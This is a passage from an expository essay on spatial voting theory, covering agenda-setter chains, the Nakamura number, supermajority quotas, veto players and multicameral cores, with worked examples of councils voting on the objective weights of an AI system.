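Suppose instead that the office must announce all its proposals in advance, and that the principals know each other's preferences and look ahead. Building on work by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, Feld and colleagues show that the outcome can then be at most 4*r* further from the centre than the status quo. For A, B and C, this bound still allows a large move. The office could announce that (3.9, −3.8) will face (2, 2), and that the winner will face (3.9, 3.9). If (3.9, −3.8) loses the first vote, (3.9, 3.9) will win the second, because B and C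 prefer it to (2, 2). A is marginally closer to (3.9, −3.8) than to (3.9, 3.9), so A votes for (3.9, −3.8) in both rounds, and so does B. Although A makes no mistake, it ends up 5.45 from its ideal point, compared with 2.83 at (2, 2).

Feld and colleagues expect yolks to be small compared with the spread of ideal points, which would make all these limits tight, but they acknowledge that their argument is weaker when there are few voters. Three principals are the worst case, and a body that sets an AI system's objectives could easily be that small.

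### A drafter who proposes one revision at a time

An agenda announced in advance also binds the agenda setter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote and cannot commit to later proposals. The number of rounds is fixed, and the voters foresee how later rounds will go.

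The outcome depends on whether the agenda setter can always find an improvement, meaning an alternative that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to the current point. If every point except the setter's favourite can be improved, then with enough rounds the setter gets the favourite, or something as close to it as desired. In the last round, the setter proposes the option it likes best among those that will pass. The voters know this, so in the previous round they compare the final outcomes that acceptance and rejection would lead to. The setter can again offer something that a majority prefers to the outcome of rejection, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

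With two dials, this fails for the office. Starting from (2, 2), its best last-round proposal would be just short of (2, −2). With one more round it can get to about (0.8, −2.2), which A and C prefer to (2, −2). It can get no further, however many rounds remain, because C's ideal point now lies in exactly the opposite direction from the office's. C therefore opposes every move the office wants, and no such move is good for both A and B. Foresight leaves the office 11.9 units from its ideal, farther than the 10.4 it could get by committing to the announced agenda above.

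Ali and colleagues prove that with two dimensions there is always such a sticking point if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideal points. With three or more dimensions and Euclidean preferences, there is almost never one. There is none if no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in one plane (with more than three dimensions, this must be true for every choice of three dimensions). The result holds even if the voters nearly agree with each other and the setter's ideal point is far from all of theirs. It also holds when the dials have limits, as long as every ideal point is inside them.

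An agenda setter who is stuck therefore has a reason to bundle in another issue, even a settled one. The setter also gains from a deadline. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models in which the possibility of endless reconsideration severely constrains the setter. A fixed release date for an AI model would provide a deadline.

### Small steps and Schofield's theorem

Attentive principals would notice that the steps in the office's chain grow from 4 units to 28, and that caution swings from 7.8 to −7.7 in a single vote. A rule that limits how far each revision can go would also stop such a chain. In an example from Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal can move the objective more than 6 units. When the objective is 2 units from the centre, one vote can still move it 2 units further out. At 10 units from the centre, one vote can move it at most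 0.58 units further out, and at 30 units, at most 0.2.

In 1978 Norman Schofield studied the limiting case, in which the current point moves continuously and a majority must gain at every moment. Miller points out that people often confuse this result with McKelvey's, though it leads to a different conclusion in two dimensions. McKelvey's chains have to jump over median lines. A and B will support lowering deference from 2 to 0, since every step helps them both, but no further. They accept a jump to (2, −1.9) only because they compare its endpoints. A continuous path that starts inside the triangle ABC can therefore circle within it but never leave.

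A third dial removes this protection. Suppose it controls how much unrequested advice the system gives, and all three principals want it at 0. The office can move it further from 0 at each step of the small cycle from (2, 2) to (2, 0) to (4, 2) and back to (2, 2), because in each vote two of the principals gain slightly more on the first two dials than they lose on the third.

| Vote | Proposal (caution, deference, advice) | Supporters | Their squared distances before | Their squared distances after |
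|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1.9) | A and B | 8.00 and 20.00 | 7.61 and 19.61 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 3.4) | B and C | 19.61 and 43.61 | 19.56 and 43.56 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 4.8) | A and C | 31.56 and 43.56 | 31.04 and 43.04 |

After three votes, caution and deference are back where they started, and the advice dial is at 4.8. Each further lap of three votes can add almost 24 to the square of the dial's setting, so 17 laps would take it to its limit of 20. The two supporters of each change gain all the way along it, so the office could divide every vote into steps as small as it liked. A cap on the size of revisions would therefore slow the drift without ending it. An objective made of weights on four goals already has three dimensions.

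### Successive revisions of a model's objectives

When an AI developer or public body updates a model's objectives version by version, and each new version needs only a majority against the one in force, the drafter has the conditions McKelvey assumed. The principals see one proposal at a time, and Feld and colleagues note that voters in that position have little choice but to vote sincerely, because they can't tell what the next proposal will be. The drafter needs to know what the principals want, but principals reveal much of this when they take part in consultations or explain their votes.

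How quickly the office can move the objective depends on the size of the yolk. With quarterly revisions, it could move A, B and C's objective from (2, 2) to (2, −13.5) in 15 months, while moving the objective a similar distance with the five principals near balance would take at least seven years. The slower pace may protect the principals less than it seems to, because they can be replaced over seven years and their successors may compare each draft only with the one before it.

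If any principal can propose the old text again, the three can return to (2, 2) as soon as they notice the drift. If each year's final draft must also win a vote against the text in force at the start of that year, the settings cannot move more than two yolk radii further from the centre in a year, however many drafts come in between. The office could still move them that far every year. Requiring unanimity for each revision would stop it at the first vote, because C would reject a move that increases its distance from 4.47 to 8.15. But any one principal could then also block any change the other two want.

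## A nine-seat council with a supermajority rule: the Nakamura number

Three principals can only choose between simple majority and unanimity, but a council of five or more can set a quota in between. Suppose nine principals each have one vote on an AI system's objectives, and replacing the current objectives takes *q* votes, where five is a simple majority and nine is unanimity. The quota needed to guarantee a stable choice, whatever the members want, depends on how many weights they have to set. The rule's Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all, links the quota to the number of weights.

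### Counting absent members

Under a seven-vote quota, a winning coalition leaves out at most two of the nine members. Four winning coalitions together leave out at most eight, so at least one member belongs to all four. Five winning coalitions can have no member in common. For example, the first four could leave out members 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, respectively, and the fifth could leave out member 9. The Nakamura number is therefore 5.

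With *n* members and a quota of *q*, a winning coalition leaves out at most *n* − *q* members, so *r* winning coalitions can have no common member only if *r*(*n* − *q*) is at least *n*. When it is, some choice of *r* winning coalitions leaves out each member at least once. The Nakamura number of a quota rule is the smallest such *r*, which is *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounded up to a whole number. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, trace this formula to papers from 1974 and 1978, before Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 paper gave the number its name.

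Under unanimity, every winning coalition includes all members, so any collection of winning coalitions has a common member and the Nakamura number is infinite. It is also infinite for any rule with a veto player. For nine seats, the formula and the two theorems below give these values.

| Votes needed | *n*/(*n* − *q*) | Nakamura number | Most options with a guaranteed core | Most dimensions with a guaranteed core |
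|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | – | infinite | any finite number | any number |

Raising the quota from five to six leaves the guarantee unchanged, but raising it to seven extends the guarantee from one dimension to three. A quota of half the votes or less would have a Nakamura number of 2, because two winning coalitions could have no member in common.

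### Choosing from a finite menu

By Nakamura's theorem, the core for a finite menu is nonempty for every possible set of rankings if and only if the menu has fewer options than the Nakamura number. Under a seven-vote quota, the core is never empty with four options, but it can be with five. Suppose the council is choosing among five drafts of the objectives, and the members rank them as follows.

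| Members | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| 3 and 4 | *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *a* |
| 5 and 6 | *c*, *d*, *e*, *a*, *b* |
| 7 and 8 | *d*, *e*, *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 9 | *e*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |

Everyone except members 3 and 4 prefers *a* to *b*, and everyone except 5 and 6 prefers *b* to *c*. The cycle continues in this way to *e*, which everyone except 1 and 2 prefers to *a*. Every draft therefore loses to another by at least seven votes to two.

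Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, use the same construction for other voting rules. They list winning coalitions that have no member in common and group voters by the first coalition on the list that they don't belong to. Each group's preferences follow the cycle except at one step, which is different for each group. At every step, the coalition that excludes the dissenting group has enough votes to win.

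With four drafts, the votes can't form a cycle. A cycle would have at most four steps, each opposed by at most two members, so at least one of the nine would have to support every step, which no consistent ranking allows. The core can't be empty either. With nine members and four drafts, at least three members must share a first choice. Those three never vote to replace it, so no rival can get more than six votes.

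Kumabe and Mihara (2010) prove a general version in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*. Suppose that for every option on the menu there were a winning coalition whose members each preferred something else on the menu. If there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, these coalitions share a member, and for each option that member would prefer another. This is impossible if every member has a favourite. The proof doesn't require members to rank the remaining options consistently, which helps if some of the voters are panels or automated evaluators whose judgements might be cyclic.

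### Choosing weights

Weights can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many options and Nakamura's theorem doesn't apply directly. A corresponding theorem covers any convex, compact set of objective vectors (compact here means bounded and including its boundary), such as the triangle of weights on three goals. If every member's preferences are continuous and convex, the core is guaranteed to be nonempty if and only if the set's dimension is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. Keiding and Peleg (1999), in *Stable Voting Procedures for Committees in Economic Environments*, credit this result to Joseph Greenberg and Michel Le Breton.

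Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked with quotas. With *m* dimensions, a core always exists if and only if

*q* > *nm*/(*m* + 1).

This is the same condition. The Nakamura number of a quota rule is at least *m* + 2 exactly when *n*/(*n* − *q*), before rounding, is greater than *m* + 1. Multiplying both sides by *n* − *q* gives *n* > (*m* + 1)(*n* − *q*), which rearranges to Greenberg's inequality.

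Greenberg also showed that with a finite menu of *T* options, the quota must exceed *n*(*T* − 1)/*T*, the same threshold as for *T* − 1 dimensions. Weights on *T* goals have *T* − 1 dimensions, so setting the weights on seven goals requires the same quota as choosing one of seven drafts.

The theorem fails without convex preferences. Suppose the five drafts in the table are five marks on a single dial. The members rank the marks as before, and each member considers a setting much worse the further it is from the nearest mark. All nine members then prefer the nearest mark to any setting between marks, and the marks form the cycle, so the core is empty under a seven-vote quota even with only one dimension.

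### Proof for Euclidean preferences

With Euclidean preferences, the core is the set of points that lie in the convex hull of every winning coalition's ideal points. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them; for three points, it is the triangle with those points as corners. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, gives this description of the core for quota rules, and Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, prove it for winning coalitions of any kind.

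To see why, suppose a vector *x* lies outside a coalition's hull, and let *p* be the point of the hull nearest to *x*. For any ideal point *v* in the hull, the angle at *p* between the directions to *x* and *v* is at least a right angle, because otherwise moving slightly from *p* towards *v* would reach a point of the hull even nearer to *x*. So *v* is closer to *p* than to *x*, and every member of the coalition prefers *p*.

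Now suppose *x* lies inside the hull, and let *y* be any rival. The points closer to *y* than to *x* all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between them. If every member's ideal point were on that side, the whole hull would be too, including *x*. But *x* cannot be closer to *y* than to itself, so at least one member does not prefer *y*. A coalition can therefore agree on a replacement for *x* exactly when *x* is outside its hull.

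The existence of a core then follows from Helly's theorem on convex sets. If every *m* + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in *m* dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. When the Nakamura number is at least *m* + 2, any *m* + 1 winning coalitions share a member, whose ideal point lies in all *m* + 1 hulls. All the hulls therefore have a common point, which is in the core. For nine members setting weights on three goals, when seven votes are needed to win, *m* is 2. Any three winning coalitions leave out at most six members, so at least three members belong to all of them.

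For the converse, suppose the Nakamura number is at most *m* + 1. Then some collection of at most *m* + 1 winning coalitions has no common member. Group the members by the first coalition that leaves them out, as Kumabe and Mihara do. Then place each group's ideal points at a different corner of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. A simplex with *m* + 1 corners fits into *m* dimensions.

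Each coalition has no member at one of the corners, so its hull lies in the face opposite that corner. Every point of the simplex is a weighted average of the corners, and a point on the face opposite a corner has zero weight on that corner. A point on all the faces would have zero weight on every corner, which is impossible because the weights sum to one. The hulls therefore have no common point, and the core is empty.

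A seven-vote rule can fail when the council sets weights on five goals. Suppose members 1 and 2 want 60 per cent on the first goal and 10 per cent on each of the others. Members 3 and 4 want 60 per cent on the second goal, 5 and 6 on the third, 7 and 8 on the fourth, and member 9 on the fifth. Whatever the current weights are, at least one is above 10 per cent. Everyone except that goal's one or two supporters would rather cut it to 10 per cent and divide the difference equally among the other four goals, so the change gets at least seven votes.

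When a proposal needs six votes to pass, three goals are enough to cause the same problem. If three members want (60, 20, 20), three want (20, 60, 20) and three want (20, 20, 60), the council behaves like the three principals who had these ideal points and voted by simple majority, because any two camps together have six votes.

The introduction to Martin and colleagues' paper gives Nakamura's limit on the number of dimensions as the Nakamura number, without subtracting 2. This must be a slip, because A, B and C have a Nakamura number of 3 and an empty core in two dimensions.

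### Chains of votes under a sufficient quota

Helly's theorem also shows that, with Euclidean preferences, a high enough quota rules out cycles. Suppose a series of votes led back to where it began. In each vote, the ideal points closer to the new setting than to the old one fill the region on one side of a flat boundary, and this region contains all the ideal points of some winning coalition. The quota ensures that any *m* + 1 of these coalitions share a member, so any *m* + 1 of the regions share a point, and by Helly's theorem all the regions share a point. A person whose ideal point was there would prefer each setting to the one before it, and would therefore prefer the first setting to itself, which is impossible.

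The agenda setter who moved A, B and C from (2, 2) to almost (2, −14) depended on cycles, since all three would have voted to go back. Cycles can't occur when nine members set weights on three goals and each change needs seven votes. So no chain of votes can end at a setting that seven members like less than the starting point, because one more vote would complete a cycle. An agenda setter can still influence, for example, which stable setting the council reaches, but can't lead the members to a setting they all like less than where they started.

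It is less clear whether members who vote strategically will reach a stable choice. Keiding and Peleg looked for voting procedures that meet two conditions. First, the winning coalitions, and no other groups, can force any outcome they like. Second, whenever members' preferences are continuous and convex, there is a way for everyone to vote such that no group could gain by jointly voting differently.

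On a compact convex set with at least two dimensions, they prove that no such procedure exists if the Nakamura number is 6 or less. This rules out such a procedure for the seven-vote rule, whose number is 5, even though that rule guarantees a stable choice of weights on three goals. The result does not cover the eight-vote rule, whose number is 9. The smallest case their impossibility theorems leave open is a council of seven with a six-vote quota choosing a point in a triangle, the shape formed by all possible weights on three goals.

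### Quotas for 2, 3, 7 and 20 goals

With weights on *k* goals there are *k* − 1 dimensions, so the quota must be more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes.

| Weighted goals | Dimensions | Quota must exceed | Votes needed out of 9 | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 51 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 7 | 67 |
| 7 | 6 | 6/7 | 8 | 86 |
| 20 | 19 | 19/20 | 9 | 96 |

A nine-member council needs unanimity to guarantee a nonempty core when it has more than eight goals, so it needs unanimity for 20. If one member may dissent, the quota is *n* − 1 and the Nakamura number is *n*, which allows *n* − 2 dimensions, or *n* − 1 weighted goals. A guarantee short of unanimity therefore requires more members than goals. For 20 goals, the smallest such council has 21 members, 20 of whom must agree.

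Rounding makes some council sizes better than others. For three goals, the quota must be more than two thirds of the votes. A council of nine therefore needs seven votes, or 78 per cent, because six is exactly two thirds. A council of ten also needs seven, which is only 70 per cent, so blocking a change takes four members instead of three.

Four principals voting by simple majority always have a core in two dimensions, because a majority is three votes, which leaves out one member and makes the Nakamura number 4. With 2*m* members, where *m* is at least 2, a simple majority leaves out *m* − 1, so *n*/(*n* − *q*) is 2 + 2/(*m* − 1). This is 4 for four members, 3 for six members, and between 2 and 3 for larger even numbers, which rounds up to 3. Odd-sized councils with at least three members also have a Nakamura number of 3. Four is therefore the only council size above two for which a simple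 majority guarantees a stable choice in more than one dimension.

### When a lower quota is enough

These quotas protect against the worst possible disagreement, but most councils will disagree less neatly. In two dimensions, a six-of-nine rule can have an empty core only if the council splits into three camps of three, spread around a triangle. By Helly's theorem, an empty core requires three winning coalitions whose hulls have no common point. Those coalitions can't have a common member, and each leaves out at most three people, so each must leave out a different three.

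If one member of the second camp joins the first, the camps have four, three and two members. The other five can no longer make a change on their own, so the first camp's ideal point is in the core. It is the only point in the core, because the first camp and either of the others together have at least six votes.

For larger groups, the quota that guarantees a core can be much higher than the quota needed for a particular set of ideal points. Miller gives two examples with 435 ideal points in two dimensions, one with a single cloud of points and the other with two opposing clusters. A core is guaranteed at 291 votes, but in both examples one exists at 230. If a very large electorate's ideal points thin out in a regular way, a quota of about 64 per cent is enough in any number of dimensions.

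Researchers have also asked in how many dimensions a core can exist without a coincidence such as the exact balance that Plott's conditions require. In *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games*, Schofield, Grofman and Feld call a core structurally stable if it survives small changes in the ideal points. They point out that the core is structurally stable under common quotas, such as two thirds and three quarters, when there are only a few dimensions.

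Saari found that, with Euclidean preferences, a core that survives small changes is possible if and only if the number of dimensions is at most 2*q* − *n*. For the council of nine, the limit is 2*q* − 9.

| Votes needed | Most dimensions in which a core always exists | Most dimensions in which a core can survive small changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
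| 9 | any number | any number |

With four or five dimensions and a seven-vote quota, some councils have a robust core and others, like the one with four pairs and a single member, have none. Up to Saari's limit, some preferences give a robust core, but a particular council may not have them. Above the limit, Euclidean preferences produce a core only by coincidence.

Saari offers an intuitive explanation for the number 2*q* − *n*. Suppose an objective passes with the minimum seven of nine votes. To replace it, the two opponents need five of its supporters to defect, which matches 2(7) − 9 = 5. If each potential defector cares about a different issue, it takes roughly one issue per defector to win over enough of them.

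He compares this with papal elections. After disputed elections by simple majority had produced rival popes, the Third Lateran Council adopted a two-thirds rule in 1179. The historian Richard Kieckhefer explained that the rule was stable because a rival could replace a pope only after the pope had alienated at least half of his original supporters.

Earlier attempts to find this limit contained a mistake. In the mid-1980s, McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* argued that in a space without boundaries, the core is almost always empty in 2*q* − *n* + 1 or more dimensions. Banks's *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (1995) showed that the proofs behind such results were incorrect and worked out what their method implied. According to Saari, the method calculated the dimension for something other than the core.

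The correction matters when preferences are smooth and convex but not Euclidean. Saari shows that with a quota of 30 out of 35, a core at someone's ideal point can be robust in up to 25 dimensions, and a core at a point that is nobody's ideal in up to 26. McKelvey and Schofield's bound would have implied that the core is almost always empty in 26 dimensions. The extra dimension disappears with Euclidean preferences, because the construction requires several members' preferences to line up in a way that small movements of their ideal points would destroy.

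The limit on dimensions rises with the size of the group. Saari calculates that a quota of 50.01 per cent can support a robust core in 100 dimensions with about half a million voters. A council of nine voting by simple majority is limited to one dimension.

### What extra votes cost

How much a higher quota enlarges the core depends on how the members disagree. The table below compares three cases. In the first, the nine members' preferred weights on caution run from 10 to 50 per cent in steps of 5. In the second, their ideal points are evenly spaced around a circle, and the table gives the core as a share of the area of the nine-sided polygon they form. The third is the council with three camps of three members.

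| Votes needed | Nine points on a line | Nine points around a circle | Three camps of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 only | empty | empty |
| 6 | 25 to 35 | 3% | empty |
| 7 | 20 to 40 | 28% | the whole triangle |
| 8 | 15 to 45 | 66% | the whole triangle |
| 9 | 10 to 50 | 100% | the whole triangle |

For members around a circle, requiring six votes works well because it produces a small core near the centre. For the three camps, requiring six votes produces no core, while requiring seven makes every point of the triangle stable, including its corners. If the system's developer had started with weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the first camp would keep its ideal indefinitely. The other six members would want to lower the first weight, but with two thirds of the votes they would still be one vote short. Under a supermajority rule, whoever writes the first version of the objectives may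 therefore have more lasting influence than most of the members who vote on it later.

The same thing can happen with a finite set of options. If four drafts receive three, two, two and two first choices, the draft with three is in the core under a seven-vote quota, even if the other six members all rank it last.

Supermajority rules also make objectives slow to follow changes in what the members want. Suppose the council with nine points on a line has the weight on caution at 40 per cent, and then every member comes to want more. Under simple majority, the weight would follow the median member. Under a seven-vote quota, it stays at 40 until every member's preferred weight has risen by more than 20 percentage points. After a rise of exactly 20, six of the nine members want a higher weight and cannot get it. This lag could be serious for an AI system whose abilities or uses change quickly,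 since the members may have good reasons to change their minds together.

Some of this rigidity is useful. It stops a narrow majority from rewriting the objectives after each change of membership, and it limits what an agenda setter can do. The rule protects the status quo only where members disagree about what should replace it, so the council can still change objectives that everyone dislikes. If the three camps started with weights of 80, 10 and 10, all nine members would vote to move towards the triangle.

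As a compromise, Saari recommends finding out how many issues a group usually decides at once and choosing the lowest quota that gives a stable core for that number. For nine members and three goals, that quota is seven votes if the council wants a guarantee. If the council accepts the risk of an exact three-way split, six votes may be better, because the core will usually be smaller and blocking a change takes four members instead of three.

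Another way to get a stable choice is to keep the lower quota but require changes to have a margin of safety. Martin and colleagues imagine a planner who knows each voter's ideal point only to within some distance. The planner makes a change only if some winning coalition would prefer it no matter where its members' true ideal points lie within that distance. They prove that this rule has a core if and only if the distance is at least the radius of the smallest ball that touches the hull of every winning coalition. Under simple majority, this ball is the yolk.

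For the three camps voting by a six-vote quota, the ball is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with a radius of about 16.3 percentage points. With exactly this margin, the only stable choice is to give each goal a third of the weight. This core is much smaller than the one under a seven-vote quota, which is the whole triangle, and it doesn't favour whichever camp the starting weights suited. But the margin has to be large enough for the disagreement. A margin of 10 points would leave these camps with an empty core, while a seven-vote quota leaves a non-empty core however far apart they are.

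## Councils with vetoes, unequal votes or two chambers

Each of the nine council members had one vote, and no single member could block a change unless the quota was unanimity. In many real bodies, some members have a veto or extra votes, or a change has to pass in two chambers. The Nakamura number applies to these rules too, but it can be hard to calculate, and for bodies with several chambers it is a poor predictor of whether a core exists.

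### One member with a veto

Suppose A, B and C still decide by majority, but no change can pass without A. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A belongs to all of them, so the Nakamura number is infinite. Freixas and Kurz note that only a veto player can make the number infinite.

A's ideal point is always in the core, because replacing it would require A's vote and A prefers no other point. This is true in any number of dimensions, whether or not preferences are convex or based on distance, as long as A has a favourite.

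When A, B and C have ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the core contains only A's ideal point. A core setting must lie in the convex hull of each winning coalition's ideal points, so it must be on both the line from A to B and the line from A to C, which meet only at (0, 0). Two votes can move the council there from the average, (2, 2). A and B replace (2, 2) with (2, 0), and then A and C replace (2, 0) with (0, 0), which cuts C's distance from its ideal point from 6.32 to 6. B and C each voted for one of the changes, but both end up 6 units from their ideal points instead of 4.47.

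The veto also ends the agenda setter's long chains. Every successful vote has to bring the settings closer to A's ideal point, so no chain can return to an earlier point. A chain that starts at (2, 2) cannot take the settings further than 2.83 units from it.

### Unequal votes

In a council of five members with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes (11 in total) and a quota of 7, a coalition wins if the members it leaves out hold at most 4 votes in total. One winning coalition can leave out the four-vote member, another the three-vote member and a one-vote member, and a third the two-vote member and the other one-vote member, so no one belongs to all three. Any two winning coalitions leave out at most 8 of the 11 votes, so they always share a member. The Nakamura number is therefore 3, and a core is guaranteed only in one dimension.

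At a quota of 8, the other members' 7 votes are not enough to win, so the four-vote member now has a veto and the Nakamura number is infinite.

| Quota | Votes a winning coalition can do without | Members with a veto | Nakamura number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | none | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | none | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | the four-vote member | infinite |
| 9 | 2 | the four- and three-vote members | infinite |
| 10 | 1 | the four-, three- and two-vote members | infinite |
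| 11 | 0 | everyone | infinite |

Under any quota, this council's Nakamura number is either at most 3 or infinite, so it can guarantee a core for weights on three goals only by giving its largest member a veto. Five members with one vote each could guarantee one without giving anybody a veto, because a four-vote quota gives them a Nakamura number of 5.

For unequal votes, the counterpart of the equal-votes formula is the total number of votes divided by the total minus the quota, rounded up. Freixas and Kurz prove that this is only a lower bound on the Nakamura number. For a quota of 7, the formula gives 11/4, which rounds up to the correct value of 3. For a quota of 8, it gives 4, although the Nakamura number is infinite.

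The formula can also be wrong when no member has a veto. In one of their examples, ten members have nine votes each, four have two and two have one, and the quota is 90 out of 100. The formula gives 10. A winning coalition can leave out at most 10 votes, so one that leaves out a nine-vote member can leave out only one more vote. Ten coalitions can each leave out a different nine-vote member, but none of them can also leave out a two-vote member. Leaving out the two-vote members takes an eleventh coalition, so the Nakamura number is 11.

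Enough one-vote members fill such gaps and make the formula exact. Another theorem by Freixas and Kurz shows that 18 of them are enough for the five-member council under a two-thirds quota. The quota is then 20 out of 29 votes, and the Nakamura number is 29/9 rounded up, or 4. This guarantees a core for three weighted goals without giving any member a veto.

### Why the number is hard to compute

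Finding the Nakamura number of a weighted council is a packing problem. The members must be divided into groups so that the council can still form a winning coalition without any one group, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of groups for which this is possible. Bartholdi, Narasimhan and Tovey (1991) reported in *Recognizing majority-rule equilibrium in spatial voting games* that finding this number is computationally difficult.

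Freixas and Kurz give a short proof that it is computationally hard to decide whether a council with unequal votes has two winning coalitions with no common member. When the quota is exactly half the votes, two such coalitions exist if and only if the members can split into two camps with equal votes. Deciding whether a list of numbers splits evenly is a standard NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly once the list is long.

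Quotas of half the votes are unusual, but the difficulty remains with a two-thirds quota. Suppose a council adds one member who has half as many votes as all the others combined. A winning coalition without that member must include everyone else, and the Nakamura number is 3 exactly when the others can be split into two groups with equal votes.

Takamiya and Tanaka, who had the designers of voting rules in mind, proved that deciding whether a given rule is stable is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. This difficulty does not matter for a council of five or fifteen, where a computer can try the groupings, but it could matter for a body with thousands of members and very unequal votes.

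Under majority rule, deciding whether any alternative can defeat a given point is also NP-complete. Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that this could be a benefit: with many voters and many dimensions, the status quo might survive simply because nobody can find a proposal that beats it. This protection seems weak, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and an agenda setter with a computer needs to find only one winning proposal. With two or three dimensions, the search is easy.

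### The Security Council and a company's shares

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. Except on procedural matters, a resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that weights alone can express the same rule. Each permanent member gets seven votes, each elected member gets one, and the quota is 39 out of 45. Without any one permanent member, the other members have only 38 votes.

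If such a council set an AI system's objectives and its members had Euclidean preferences, the core would contain the whole convex hull of the permanent members' ideal points, whatever the elected members preferred, because the five would never all agree to replace a point inside it. A point outside the hull can also be in the core, but only if at least seven of the ten elected members decline to support each move away from it that all five permanent members want.

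The core exists however many goals there are, but the status quo is hard to change, as under a high quota, and power in the council is very unequal. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) calculates that the permanent members hold 98.15 per cent of the voting power. A member's voting power is the share of all possible orders of joining in which its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one.

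Anthropic's share structure gives one holder a majority of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, which is stronger than a veto. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, a company formed by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of those votes. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elect a majority of the board. The founders' share counts towards electing the other directors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the public offering had closed.

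Anthropic's stockholders vote on directors and other corporate business, but the company writes the constitution for its Claude models. Any influence shareholders have over the models' objectives is indirect, through the board.

Wherever a bare majority of votes decides, the founders' share wins alone and nothing can win without it, so the Nakamura number is infinite and the core is whatever the share's holder likes best. But seven people hold the share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split the same way as those of the public's shares. If any four founders can direct the share, the rule is in effect a majority vote among seven, with a Nakamura number of 3. On a question with two or more dimensions, the founders' votes could then cycle, as in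 any other committee of seven.

The arrangement can also change over time. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would mean the trust has no veto.

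### Two or more chambers

Some rules require a majority in each of several groups. Humphreys (2007), in *Existence of a multicameral core*, gives the example of Northern Ireland's assembly, where a majority of nationalists and a majority of unionists must approve a bill. A developer could similarly require both its board and a panel of users to approve any change to a model's objectives.

Adding chambers usually leaves the Nakamura number at 3. When each chamber has three majorities with no common member, combining them across chambers gives three winning coalitions with no common member. The number for the whole body is the highest among its chambers, so it rises to 4 if one chamber has four members, and it is infinite if one chamber has a single member, who then has a veto.

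Adding a second chamber does not raise the Nakamura number, but it can create a core. Suppose A, B and C form one chamber, and the other has members with ideal points (20, 20), (20, 14) and (14, 20). Neither chamber has a core by itself, but when a change needs a majority in both, the core is the line of settings from (3, 3) to (17, 17).

At (10, 10), for example, any move that two members of the first chamber prefer must lower the sum of caution and deference, and any move that two members of the second prefer must raise it, so no move can do both. A setting off the diagonal loses to the nearest point on it, because the diagonal is a median line for both chambers. The old average, (2, 2), loses to (3, 3), which everyone except A prefers.

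The two chambers have a core because the disagreement between them is greater than the disagreement within each. If the second chamber's members had the same three ideal points as A, B and C, both chambers would support the same changes and the core would be empty.

Humphreys proves a general version for chambers with odd numbers of members and Euclidean preferences. With at least as many chambers as dimensions, a core can exist without any special alignment of ideal points, provided that the chambers are far enough apart in a precise geometric sense. With *m* ≥ 2 chambers and more than (4*m* − 2)/3 dimensions, the core is empty unless the ideal points are specially aligned. For two, three or four chambers, this rules out a robust core whenever there are more dimensions than chambers. For five or more chambers, the result leaves some cases open, such as five chambers and six dimensions.

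Two chambers can therefore have a robust core when they set weights on three goals, but not on four. In the example, adding a third dial would leave no stable setting if no four of the six ideal points lay in one plane, even if members disagreed only slightly about that dial. If the disagreement were small, though, settings on the old core line would lose only to nearby settings.

A third chamber can make the core thicker. With two dials and three chambers whose yolks are far enough apart, every setting in a region between the yolks is in the core, even if no two of the chambers would have a core on their own. The core stays fairly central because it lies within the convex hull of the chambers' yolks. A high quota in a single chamber, by contrast, can make even extreme settings stable.

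### Voting on who gets a vote

All these rules take the list of voters as given, but existing members often vote on who should be on it. Vincent Lageschulte and Joel Nishimura study such votes in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*. Each current voter compares the outcomes that the present electorate and a proposed one would choose, and a majority decides whether to switch.

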